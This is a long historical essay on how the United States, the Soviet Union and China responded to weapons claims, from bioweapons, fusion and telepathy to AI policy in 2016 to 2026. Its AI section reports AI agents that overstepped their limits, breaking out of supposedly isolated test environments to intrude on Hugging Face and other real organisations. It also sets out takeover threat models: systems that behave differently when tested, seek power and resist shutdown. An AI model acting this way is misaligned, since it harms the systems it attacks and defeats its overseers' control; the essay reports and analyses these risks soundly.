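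In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and many Western scientists found this plausible. The programme stayed secret until Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it to British and American intelligence. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected to the United States in 1992 and later published a memoir. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. He promised to let British and American experts into the sites, but the military institutes never opened. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have again denied that there was an offensive programme.

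### Why a hidden weapon cannot deter

American leaders did not know that the Soviet Union had engineered germs, so the germs could not affect their decisions. Zilinskas says Moscow accepted this drawback in return for surprise. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government could hardly reveal the weapons without admitting that it had broken the treaty.

The Soviet Union had also disliked publicity before the treaty. In February 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov, who was in charge of the armed forces, said publicly that the country would keep its promise not to use poison gas or bacteria, but was "fully prepared" to use them if an enemy did. This was a clear deterrent threat, but other leaders considered it a gross indiscretion because they wanted the world to think that only capitalist countries had such weapons.

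The Soviet weapons could not deter a war because they were secret. According to *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012), Soviet planners wanted to use them during a war, to kill Americans who had survived a nuclear attack. Former scientists also mentioned China, whose huge population worried Soviet generals after the border fighting of 1969. Nazi Germany's tabun likewise could not deter an Allied gas attack, because the Allies did not know it existed.

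### The warning about mirror bacteria

The molecules of life can take two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed components and their DNA from right-handed ones. Chemists can already make mirror-image versions of some of these molecules, which are useful because the body breaks them down more slowly. Nobody has made a *mirror bacterium*, which would consist entirely of reversed molecules.

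In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), written by 38 scientists, warned against creating mirror life. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by their shape, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to infect it. A 299-page technical report gave the evidence. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of the signatories had once hoped to create mirror life, but their analysis changed their minds. The scientists thought the capability was at least a decade away.

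Zimmer (2024), in *The New York Times*, reported that the scientists wanted a ban on research that could lead to a mirror organism, and would reconsider only if convincing evidence showed that mirror life posed no extraordinary danger. UNIAN's *"Дзеркальні бактерії" можуть наражати на небезпеку все життя на Землі* adds that they asked funders to refuse support for such projects, while allowing supervised work on individual mirror molecules to continue. Some of them later wrote in *Think Global Health* that self-restraint by scientists would not be enough and that governments had to act.

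The danger from mirror bacteria is still a prediction, and nobody can settle the matter by experiment without making one. A mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use. According to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British scientific advisers noted that its reversed structure might help it evade immunity but also make it less able to infect ordinary cells.

The American government has gone furthest in written policy. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal money for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, including, according to a footnote, the creation of mirror organisms. The administration released the policy on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), and Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function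 Policy* (2026) reported that it would take effect in mid-November. The policy doesn't ban privately funded work, and states that doing so would need further legislation. It also exempts purely computational research unless that research involves a foreign country or institution on a list of concern.

Three days after the release, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out policy responses. This overlooks the footnote, though a single footnote does not amount to a strategy. Elsewhere the response was mostly advice. The UN secretary-general's scientific advisers issued a warning in 2026, and in September an international conference in Singapore discussed what rules were needed.

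If the 38 scientists are right, mirror bacteria are like the high-risk case in the first section's model, where a country does not gain by building, whatever its rival does. Governments will hold back for that reason only if they believe the warning. RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) argues that prevention is the only reliable defence, because the knowledge would spread quickly once one organism existed. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which summarises RAND's fuller plan, some people might try to create mirror bacteria anyway because they reject the warning, think they can control the risk, or want a weapon.

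The plan therefore recommends that the United States work with China from the start, on the grounds that secrecy is unworkable and destabilising and that an agreement among allies alone might provoke competition. The Soviet case supports this, since Moscow filled gaps in its knowledge with an imaginary American programme. But it also shows that publishing a warning carries a risk, because Rosebury's book encouraged Soviet officials to invest in biological weapons. A long public report on how dangerous an organism would be could likewise interest someone seeking a weapon. The 38 scientists at least published while the technology was far off, when a malicious reader could do little with the idea.

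### Answers to the five questions

1. **Who made the discovery?** An industrial chemist discovered tabun, and he was an outsider for only a few months before the army took over his work. American university biologists developed recombinant DNA and were outsiders to the Soviet programme throughout. Ovchinnikov, a civilian scientist, took the idea to the Soviet leadership.

2. **Which governments learned of it, and when?** Only the German government knew of tabun until 1945. Every government could read about recombinant DNA from 1972, but Soviet leaders had heard where the research was going a year or two earlier.

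3. **What did it prove?** Schrader's work proved to Germany that nerve gas was feasible and how to make it. The American papers showed how to move genes between organisms, but not that an engineered germ would be a useful weapon.

4. **Did governments answer the discovery or a rival?** Germany answered the discovery. The Soviet Union answered a belief about an American programme that no longer existed, and scientists and officers who wanted the money encouraged that belief.

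5. **Did deterrence stop states from building the technology, from using it, or from neither?** It did not stop either state from building. Fear of retaliation probably stopped Germany from using tabun. The Soviet Union planned to use its germs mainly in a nuclear war, so whatever prevented that war also prevented their use.

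## Two false alarms from third countries: Argentine fusion and telepathy at sea

In the cases so far, the technology was real, even when a government was badly wrong about its rival. But in 1951 Argentina announced a source of atomic energy that it did not have, and in 1959 and 1960 French magazines reported on telepathy experiments aboard an American submarine, though no such experiments took place. Both stories came from third countries, but they are part of the history of secret research in the United States and the Soviet Union.

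### Perón's announcement

On 24 March 1951 Argentina's president, Juan Perón, announced "the controlled liberation of atomic energy" from hydrogen. He promised that people would one day buy energy in half-litre bottles, like milk. Time's *Perón's Atom* (1951) reported that he made a show of keeping the foreign press out. Ronald Richter, an Austrian-born scientist, had done the work in a concrete bunker on Huemul, an island in an Andean lake. *Proyecto Huemul*, an account by the international fusion project ITER, puts the cost at nearly 250 million euros in today's money.

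Richter claimed to have achieved *controlled fusion*, the joining of light atomic nuclei in a reactor rather than a bomb. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only if they move extremely fast. *Magnetic Fusion* (Phillips, 1983) gives the temperature needed as about 100 million degrees Celsius, which would vaporise any container. Richter had fed hydrogen into an electric arc, which is nowhere near that hot. His evidence was a Geiger counter reading, which cannot distinguish fusion from other sources of radiation. The United States, with far more money and physicists, was still a year and a half from its first thermonuclear explosion.

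Physicists abroad quickly dismissed the claim, but Argentina took longer to do so. The physicist Javier Luzuriaga blames the delay on the project's secrecy and Argentine physicists' distrust of Perón's government. Perón eventually sent in investigators, who reported in September 1952. One of them, José Balseiro, calculated that Richter's method could not work. That December, according to Physics Today, the government reportedly dismissed all 300 workers and arrested Richter.

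### Spitzer's fifty thousand dollars

Lyman Spitzer was a 36-year-old astrophysicist at Princeton, where his colleague John Wheeler was setting up a study of the hydrogen bomb because of the Korean War. In the usual story, Spitzer's father telephoned him with the news from Argentina, and while skiing in Aspen, Colorado, Spitzer worked out how to trap a hot gas in a magnetic field. Hammett (2024), in *Lyman Spitzer’s Legacy of Innovation in the Quest for Fusion Energy*, suspects that part of this is apocryphal. He adds that Spitzer was unusually well prepared because he had been studying hot gas between the stars for years.

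Charged particles spiral along magnetic field lines, so a field bent into a ring might keep them circling without touching a wall. But in a simple ring they drift outwards. Spitzer twisted the ring into a figure of eight, so that the drift in one loop would cancel the drift in the other. He called the machine a stellarator. The Atomic Energy Commission gave him $50,000 for the first year. By the time his colleague Robert Ellis (1958) described it in Princeton's alumni magazine, it was a $34 million project.

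The commission could fund Spitzer without believing Richter's claims. According to ORNL, the national laboratory at Oak Ridge, the commission went on to fund experiments at several laboratories, although the Argentine results had quickly turned out to be spurious. The idea was not new in America. Edward Teller had held seminars on controlled fusion at Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946, and early experiments there had failed, but nobody had a large programme. Perón's announcement probably started the Princeton project, and may only have hastened the other American work.

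### Moscow had already begun

The Soviet work began in July 1950 with a letter from Oleg Lavrentiev, a sergeant on the Pacific island of Sakhalin, who suggested confining hydrogen nuclei with electric fields. Andrei Sakharov reviewed the letter, saw problems with electric fields and thought of magnetic ones instead. He and Igor Tamm then designed a reactor, and by February 1951 the proposal had reached Beria.

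Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov (2001), in *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion*, say that Perón's announcement stimulated the official programmes in both countries, but their chronology supports only a weaker version of this claim for the Soviet Union.

| 1951 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Perón makes his announcement | Press reports |
| Late March | Spitzer hears of it and thinks about magnetic fields | Recollection |
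| 5 April | Stalin approves a laboratory model of a magnetic reactor | Government order |
| Mid-April | A minister rushes into Kurchatov's study with a magazine reporting Richter's success | Recollection of Igor Golovin, Kurchatov's deputy |
| 5 May | Stalin approves a full research programme | Government resolution |
| 11–12 May | Spitzer meets the Atomic Energy Commission and submits his proposal | The proposal itself |

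According to Golovin, Kurchatov told Beria about the magazine at once, and Beria urgently called a meeting to decide how to organise the work. That would explain why the detailed resolution followed so soon. But Stalin had already approved a reactor model, so the news sped up an existing Soviet programme. The dates come from documents, but the claim that the magazine sped up the work depends on Golovin's memory.

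Richter's claim had little visible effect in Britain. George Thomson, who had raised the alarm about uranium in 1939, patented a ring-shaped fusion reactor with a colleague in 1946, and experiments were running by 1949. British scientists wanted corroboration before they believed Richter. Shafranov and colleagues list no British event for 1951.

### Why fusion research did not become an arms race

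Fusion research had a military purpose at first. A working reactor would give off neutrons, which can turn other materials into tritium for hydrogen bombs or uranium-233 for fission bombs. Sakharov calculated that a large reactor might make 100 grams of tritium a day, or eighty times as much uranium-233. Shafranov and colleagues say that the main motive in both countries was to avoid falling behind in the most powerful weapons. The Soviet work was so secret that even classified reports used code words. "High-temperature plasma in a magnetic field" became "high-altitude goo in a jet".

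The machines did not work well enough to be worth hiding. In July 1952 a Soviet group detected neutrons and briefly thought it had achieved fusion, but further tests showed that the neutrons came from something else. For years afterwards, temperatures in the machines stayed below half a million degrees. Meanwhile both countries built hydrogen bombs without a fusion reactor, so they no longer urgently needed one to make bomb material. Fusion still offered the prospect of cheap electricity, but there was little reason to keep the research secret for that purpose when nobody could produce any.

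Moscow lowered the secrecy classification in December 1954. A year later The Daily Princetonian (1955) reported that Princeton's president had confirmed the university was doing secret fusion research. In April 1956 Kurchatov lectured on the Soviet work at Harwell, the British atomic research centre, and proposed collaborating. According to the Kurchatov Institute's fusion journal, his hosts were quite unprepared to discuss it, apparently because their government had not authorised them to.

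In September 1958 the three countries presented their work at a United Nations conference in Geneva and found that they had been working along much the same lines, except on the stellarator. The American physicist Marshall Rosenbluth was surprised that the Soviets seemed to have one too. He later recalled a Soviet colleague telling him that it was a fake, added because the head of the Soviet programme would not let the Americans have something his side had not thought of. His account is second-hand, but the Kurchatov journal also says that the Soviets had no stellarator programme and showed the idea only in outline.

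Competition continued, but outsiders could now check the results, whereas secrecy had kept Richter's claim from being checked in Argentina for more than a year. In January 1958 the British announced a very high temperature in a machine called ZETA, but the claim proved wrong. Ten years later many Western physicists doubted a Soviet claim of about 10 million degrees in a *tokamak*, the ring-shaped machine that grew out of Sakharov and Tamm's design. The Soviets invited a British team to bring five tons of laser equipment and measure the temperature. The team confirmed the claim in 1969, and Princeton converted its largest stellarator into a tokamak within months.

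### The submarine in dry dock

Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so a submerged submarine is hard to contact. Telepathy would solve the problem even if it could carry only one code word, which could tell the crew to surface and listen. Ebon (1986), in *Psychic Studies*, traces Soviet interest to a French report that the American navy had contacted a submarine by telepathy. In February 1960 the magazine *Science et Vie* claimed that the nuclear submarine *Nautilus* had received mental signals from a base in Maryland with 70 per cent success. Similar reports had appeared in France the year before.

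The Americans denied the story. *Nautilus* had been in dry dock for her first major overhaul at the time of the supposed test, and the Air Force colonel whom the story placed at the experiment said it had never happened. But a navy that had tested telepathy in secret would presumably have denied it too, so Moscow would have had little reason to believe the denial. Gérald Messadié, who wrote the *Science et Vie* article, told Ebon two decades later that he had fallen for a hoax. His informant was Jacques Bergier, a writer who claimed to have intelligence connections and whose motive is unknown.

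Leonid Vasiliev, a physiologist, founded a parapsychology laboratory at Leningrad's university in 1960, according to the Psi Encyclopedia. The timing suggests that the French story helped. Ebon, who had worked for an American parapsychology foundation, says that Soviet researchers seized on the story to show what the Americans were doing, and at least one Russian article began from it. This is contemporary evidence that Soviet writers used the report, but not that it persuaded the officials who provided the money.

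Vasiliev was interested in telepathy before the French reports. Kuchinov writes that Vasiliev had run a laboratory on the subject from 1932 to 1937, testing whether electromagnetic waves carried thoughts. Metal screens made no difference to his results, which counted against the theory. In 1959, still before the reports, he published a pamphlet with a chapter on "mental radio". Khrushchev's rule had also made such subjects safer to discuss. As with Soviet fusion, the foreign news probably hastened work that was already starting.

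The later Soviet work is harder to assess. A laboratory at Moscow's Popov Institute organised long-distance telepathy tests. In one, the sender was told to imagine beating up the receiver, because strong emotions supposedly helped. A newspaper called the test a success but published no details of how the researchers monitored it. The authorities closed the laboratory in 1975 and opened a successor in 1978, apparently under tighter military and secret-service control.

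### The American psychic programme

American interest grew in the 1970s. The popular 1970 book *Psychic Discoveries Behind the Iron Curtain* described the Soviet experiments. In 1972 a report for the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that Soviet researchers might eventually learn to read secret American documents or kill officials from a distance. That year the CIA gave about $50,000 to the Stanford Research Institute (later SRI International) in California to study *remote viewing*, the supposed ability to describe places one cannot see.

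The 1972 report shows that American intelligence was worried about Soviet work. The evidence linking that worry to the funding comes more from Harold Puthoff, the physicist who led the research at SRI. He later recalled CIA visitors telling him that most Western scientists thought the subject was nonsense, but that the scale of the Soviet effort worried the agency.

Some of the information reaching American intelligence was no better than what had reached Moscow. Lewis's newspaper report *Is ESP Really Part of a Soviet Secret Weapon?*, which American intelligence kept on file, described an émigré's account of a secret psychic laboratory in Siberia. It also cited Jacques Bergier, the source of the *Nautilus* hoax, a French scientist and former intelligence agent who thought telepathy might serve as a weapon.

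In the 1980s the columnist Jack Anderson wrote that the Soviet Union was outspending the United States on occult research by at least 70 to 1, a claim that recalls the missile gap. Ebon thought probably nobody, even in Moscow, knew the total.

The American programme passed to the military and had several names, the last of them Stargate. It cost about $20 million over more than two decades. In 1995 the CIA had the American Institutes for Research evaluate it. Jessica Utts, a statistician, thought the laboratory results established a psychic ability. Ray Hyman, a psychologist, agreed that chance did not explain them but thought that flaws in the experiments might. The evaluation was much clearer on practical use. The descriptions were vague, often wrong and open to interpretation, and had never guided an intelligence operation. The government closed the programme that year.

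### Paying to check a doubtful claim

A government can doubt a claim and still have reason to spend money on it. In the model from the first section, building is worthwhile when *p*(50 + 50*q*) exceeds the cost, where *p* is the chance that the weapon is real and *q* the chance that the rival builds it. Suppose a government puts *p* at only 1 per cent. At the original cost of 20 it should do nothing, because the expression is at most 1. If the cost is only 0.6, building is worthwhile when *q* exceeds 0.2. If the rival is certain to build, doing nothing carries a 1 per cent chance of losing 100, an expected loss of 1, so the government should spend the 0.6.

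This slightly overstates the case for a small programme, which can at best discover whether a weapon is possible. If it is, the government still has to pay 20 to build it. The chance of that is one in a hundred, so the expected cost is 0.2. Subtracting this from the left side means that *q* must exceed 0.6. The case for a small programme therefore depends heavily on what the rival seems to be doing.

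The mechanism fits telepathy better than fusion. Richter's method was hopeless, but fusion powers the stars and American physicists were already designing a hydrogen bomb, so *p* for fusion in general was not tiny. Spitzer also had a plausible idea of his own. For telepathy, fear of a rival had to be nearly the only reason to pursue the research.

The argument's obvious weakness is that it would also justify a programme for the next rumour, including one about alien technology. A hundred programmes at 0.6 each cost 60, three times as much as one real weapon. A government should also stop when its own research fails. If *p* drops to 0.1 per cent, the left side is at most 0.1 and even the small programme is a waste.

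Secrecy makes such a race harder to stop. Each government knows about its own failures but knows only that its rival's programme continues, which it can take as a sign of progress. Ebon reasoned this way when he wrote that the Soviets' persistence suggested "at the very least that they remain encouraged". But American research continued just as long without producing anything useful. Two governments can therefore keep each other racing towards a technology that does not exist, each correctly believing that the other is working on it.

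### Answers to the five questions

1. **Who made the discovery?** Nobody, since there was none. Richter worked for the Argentine government and Messadié for a French magazine, so both were outsiders to the American and Soviet programmes.

2. **Which governments learned of it, and when?** Perón's announcement was in newspapers around the world within days, though Kurchatov apparently heard of it three weeks later. The *Nautilus* story was public from 1959 or 1960.

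3. **What did it prove?** Nothing about either technology. The *Nautilus* story claimed that a rival already had telepathy, which was false.

4. **Did governments answer the discovery or a rival?** In fusion, they mostly backed their own physicists' ideas, partly for fear of falling behind in weapons. In telepathy, Soviet researchers pointed to an imaginary American programme, and the Americans later answered a real Soviet one that had no useful results.

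5. **Did deterrence stop states from building the technology, from using it, or from neither?** From neither. Nobody threatened anyone over this research, and it produced no weapon to use.

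## Artificial intelligence: how governments answered news from companies, 2016 to 2026

Private companies built nearly all of the AI systems that have alarmed governments. They announce their results to customers and investors, so every government learns of them within days, and AI is the closest thing to a shared signal since fission. The main difference from fission is that investors pay for most AI research, whereas a government that wanted an atomic bomb had to find the money itself. A government can now get a stronger AI industry by leaving its companies alone. In the model from the first section, the cost of building falls from 20 to almost nothing, so a state builds at almost any *p* and gives up more by restraining its companies than by letting them build.

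### AlphaGo and China's plan of 2017

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. Go has too many positions for a computer to search them all, and many experts had thought such a victory was a decade away. In May 2017 AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Less than two months later China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth 1 trillion yuan. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment".

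The dates suggest a smaller role for AlphaGo. The State Council made AI a priority of its "Internet Plus" policy in July 2015, eight months before the match in Seoul. The Obama administration published an AI research strategy in October 2016, which Chinese planners could read. AlphaGo probably helped officials get attention and money for a national plan they already wanted.

AlphaGo belonged to an American company and caused little alarm in Washington. American officials seem to have reacted more to China's plan. Congress set up a commission on AI and national security in 2018, and in February 2019 President Trump signed an order on maintaining American leadership in AI.

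### ChatGPT and the chip controls

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Specialists had known for two years that OpenAI's models could write essays and simple computer code, so the release mainly showed how useful and popular such a system could be.

The US Commerce Department issued controls on exports of advanced chips to China on 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before ChatGPT was released, so they could not have been a response to its release. The controls restricted sales of the chips that companies use to train large models, and of the machines for making such chips. ChatGPT may have influenced the tightening of October 2023, which extended the controls to slower chips that Nvidia, the leading maker, had designed for China to stay within the first rules.

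China responded to ChatGPT by regulating its own companies. From August 2023, providers of public chatbots had to uphold "core socialist values", and the more influential services needed a security assessment. That October, President Biden ordered developers of the largest American models to report their safety tests to the government.

The United States and China also began to talk about AI. Both signed a declaration on its risks at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and their officials discussed it in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

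### DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that solved mathematical and programming problems about as well as the best comparable model OpenAI then sold. DeepSeek estimated that the computing for the underlying model's final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. It had used slower chips that Nvidia designed for China. DeepSeek also published the model and a paper on its methods, so outsiders learned both that such a model was feasible and much of how to build one.

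A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day, and Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. But several American measures announced that month came too early to be responses to R1. A week before R1 appeared, the outgoing Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to most of the world. Trump revoked Biden's order on safety tests the day R1 came out. The next day OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House that they would invest up to $500 billion in American data centres.

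Beijing treated DeepSeek as a success. In February 2025 Xi invited its founder to a televised meeting with business leaders. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that Beijing adopted the company's cheaper models in a push for "algorithmic sovereignty". At a summit that November, Xi promoted a world organisation that could set rules for AI. Chinese officials wanted to base it in Shanghai. The United States had rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies.

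### Mythos and the intrusions of summer 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, announced Claude Mythos Preview. It gave the model only to selected organisations, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a general release might have helped criminals.

In July, during a test of their hacking skills, a group of OpenAI's *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part in the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models, including a successor to Mythos Preview, had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

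After AlphaGo, ChatGPT and DeepSeek had shown what AI could do for its owner, the intrusions showed that the owner could lose control of it, at least for a few days. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators in the laboratories, agreement among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to accept such evaluators too.

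Trump did not want a slowdown. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that he argued a slowdown could give Chinese firms an advantage, and that existing law enforcement could deal with people who misused AI. It also reports that technology executives at the White House signed a promise to police themselves, which Trump called "morally binding". On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Trump calls all AI "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake.

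Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026) reports that his panel had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. It would also review the government's mechanisms for reporting hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to improve the federal response under existing laws. The panel thus aims both to keep the United States ahead and to study the dangers, and it has no new powers for either.

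It is hard to attribute any of this to Mythos alone, because the intrusions followed within months and gave politicians a simpler explanation. The effects of the earlier signals are easier to check by comparing dates.

| Signal | Measure | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | China lists AI as a priority | 8 months before |
| | China's national AI plan | 16 months after |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | American chip controls | 8 weeks before |
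| | Chinese rules on chatbots take effect | 8 months after |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | 1 week before |
| | American AI action plan, *Winning the Race* | 6 months after |

A measure that came after the news was not necessarily a response to it, either. Trump had ordered work on the action plan in his first week in office, before DeepSeek caused stock prices to fall.

### Is it an arms race?

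American officials talk as if they were in a race. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that does most mental work at least as well as the most competent people. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!".

Private investment also looks like a race, though a lopsided one. Stanford University's *AI Index* of 2025 put private investment in AI during 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. The comparison leaves out Chinese state funding, which is harder to measure. Most of the American money came from investors seeking a profit, who would have had reason to spend it even without Chinese competition.

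To count as an arms race, the spending would also have to be military and a response to the other side. The clearest evidence concerns chips. The United States limits what China can buy, partly for military reasons, and China responds by building its own chip industry. Armed forces are competing too. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, an Atlantic Council analyst says the Chinese army wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its opponents. A country can compete in this race for military uses of AI, such as analysing intelligence or picking out targets, without trying to build superintelligence.

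Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear to be racing for superintelligence. Its leaders do not talk or act in public as if they were trying to get there first. Neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Even the United States has been inconsistent, repeatedly loosening its chip controls and agreeing to let China buy Nvidia's H200, a fairly advanced chip, under licence.

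They also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has studied the rhetoric of the AI race and traces the story of a Chinese bid for superintelligence "almost entirely" to people and organisations linked to the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the government does and benefit if fear of China keeps regulation light. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The US Air Force had a similar conflict of interest during the missile gap, when it gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles while seeking money for its own.

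The companies could be right even if they are acting out of self-interest, and self-interest is a poor explanation for what some of them have said. Amodei argued in 2024 that democracies should build up a lead in AI, but two years later he asked for a slower pace, which would cost Anthropic money unless its competitors slowed down too. Officials also have their own reasons to talk about a race. For example, a president who already dislikes regulation can use the race to argue against it.

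Those who think the race is real can reply that China's public restraint is weak evidence. The American bomb project also left few public traces in 1942, and Flerov detected it only because American physicists had stopped publishing. China may also be holding back because it lacks chips, in which case its restraint doesn't show that it would decline to race if it could. After the November meeting in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was probably many years behind in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China also doesn't need to aim at superintelligence, since ordinary commercial progress might take its companies most of the way there.

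This reply is a good reason not to treat China's present policy as permanent, but a weaker reason for an American sprint. If a shortage of chips is holding China back, the United States has some time it could use to make its own systems safer. A sprint might also give China the reason to race that it has so far lacked, which is Rendall and colleagues' main worry.

### Three dangers of a race

The first danger Rendall and colleagues describe is that another country might reach superintelligence before the United States.

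The second is war. A race would speed up the automation of armed forces and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power might automate its launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments could look at the same balance of power and each conclude that it would win.

A government might attack first if it expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage soon. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would go to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The two countries could also fight over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

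The political scientist James Fearon is less worried. He argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against a superintelligence, so a country that fell behind in AI could still retaliate. This matches the case in the model where surviving weapons reduce both the gain from being the only one to build and the loss from going without. Rendall and colleagues answer that an unfounded fear of a first strike can still make governments quick to use force. Both can be right, because weapons that would survive a strike reduce this danger only if the government that owns them believes they would survive.

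The third danger is that nobody stays in control. Developers train an AI system by rewarding the behaviour they want, which tells them little about why the system behaves that way. The system may act differently once it is in use, and some current systems can often detect when they are being tested. More power and resources would help with almost any goal, so a superintelligence with the wrong goals might seek them at people's expense, even without malice. It would also have reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

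A race makes this worse because safety work takes time. Developers would spend less effort on it, keep more secrets and find it harder to work with scientists on the other side. The least cautious developer could decide the outcome for everybody, even if the others were careful. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research projects on AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

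This part of the argument depends on predictions about systems that do not exist. Rendall and colleagues accept that none of these scenarios is certain, and they cite a 2023 review that found it hard to be very confident either that such AI poses a large risk to human existence or that it poses none. The intrusions of 2026 are better evidence than anyone had when that review appeared, because real systems broke rules while pursuing a goal their developers had set, but they were still far from a takeover.

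The third danger matches the variant of the model in which the weapon may cause a disaster for everyone. This risk restrains the two governments only if both believe in it, but Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the technology was "almost completely good".

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the danger was a reason to race. He wrote that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and use part of that lead to work on safety. It could then negotiate an international safety system from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan requires China to watch the United States approach superintelligence without attacking, and then to accept American terms. The plan also requires an American government that wants to use its lead for safety.

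Trump's remarks in September 2026 are a partial test of that last condition. He said the United States was ahead of China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". If he was right, this was the kind of lead Aschenbrenner had in mind. Trump gave it as a reason not to share technology with China, and said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

Rendall and colleagues propose that governments share research on how to keep AI under control, even if they agree on nothing else. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country benefits when its rival loses control of a dangerous system, so sharing this research needs much less trust than limiting development. However, sharing would not slow any country down, and some safety research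 may even speed up the race by making AI more useful.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

Trump made his remark about brakes at the end of a summit with Xi in Washington. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two governments agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to discuss AI's risks and benefits. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to use Trump's term for AI, but Beijing did not use it in its own statement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both promised another exchange by the end of November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took this to mean the leaders' next meeting, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in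 Shenzhen.

According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the American aim for the dialogue was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The summer's incidents show why a channel might be useful. If runaway American AI agents broke into a Chinese network, Beijing could easily mistake the accident for an attack.

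Days later the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. BIS (2026), the department's export control bureau, said the rule would stop Chinese companies from getting round existing limits by using American chips remotely in other countries' data centres. A supplier now needs a licence for chips that it knows will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a company based in China more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if their use changes, and that the government formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had never enforced. The new rule weakens an argument made by Rendall and colleagues, who had cited the loosening of chip controls as a sign that Washington was not fully racing.

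The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes hand-holding, a brief hug and a warm tone despite friction over chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) notes that two Chinese ministries had objected to the rule, and reports Xi's call for the two countries to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control.

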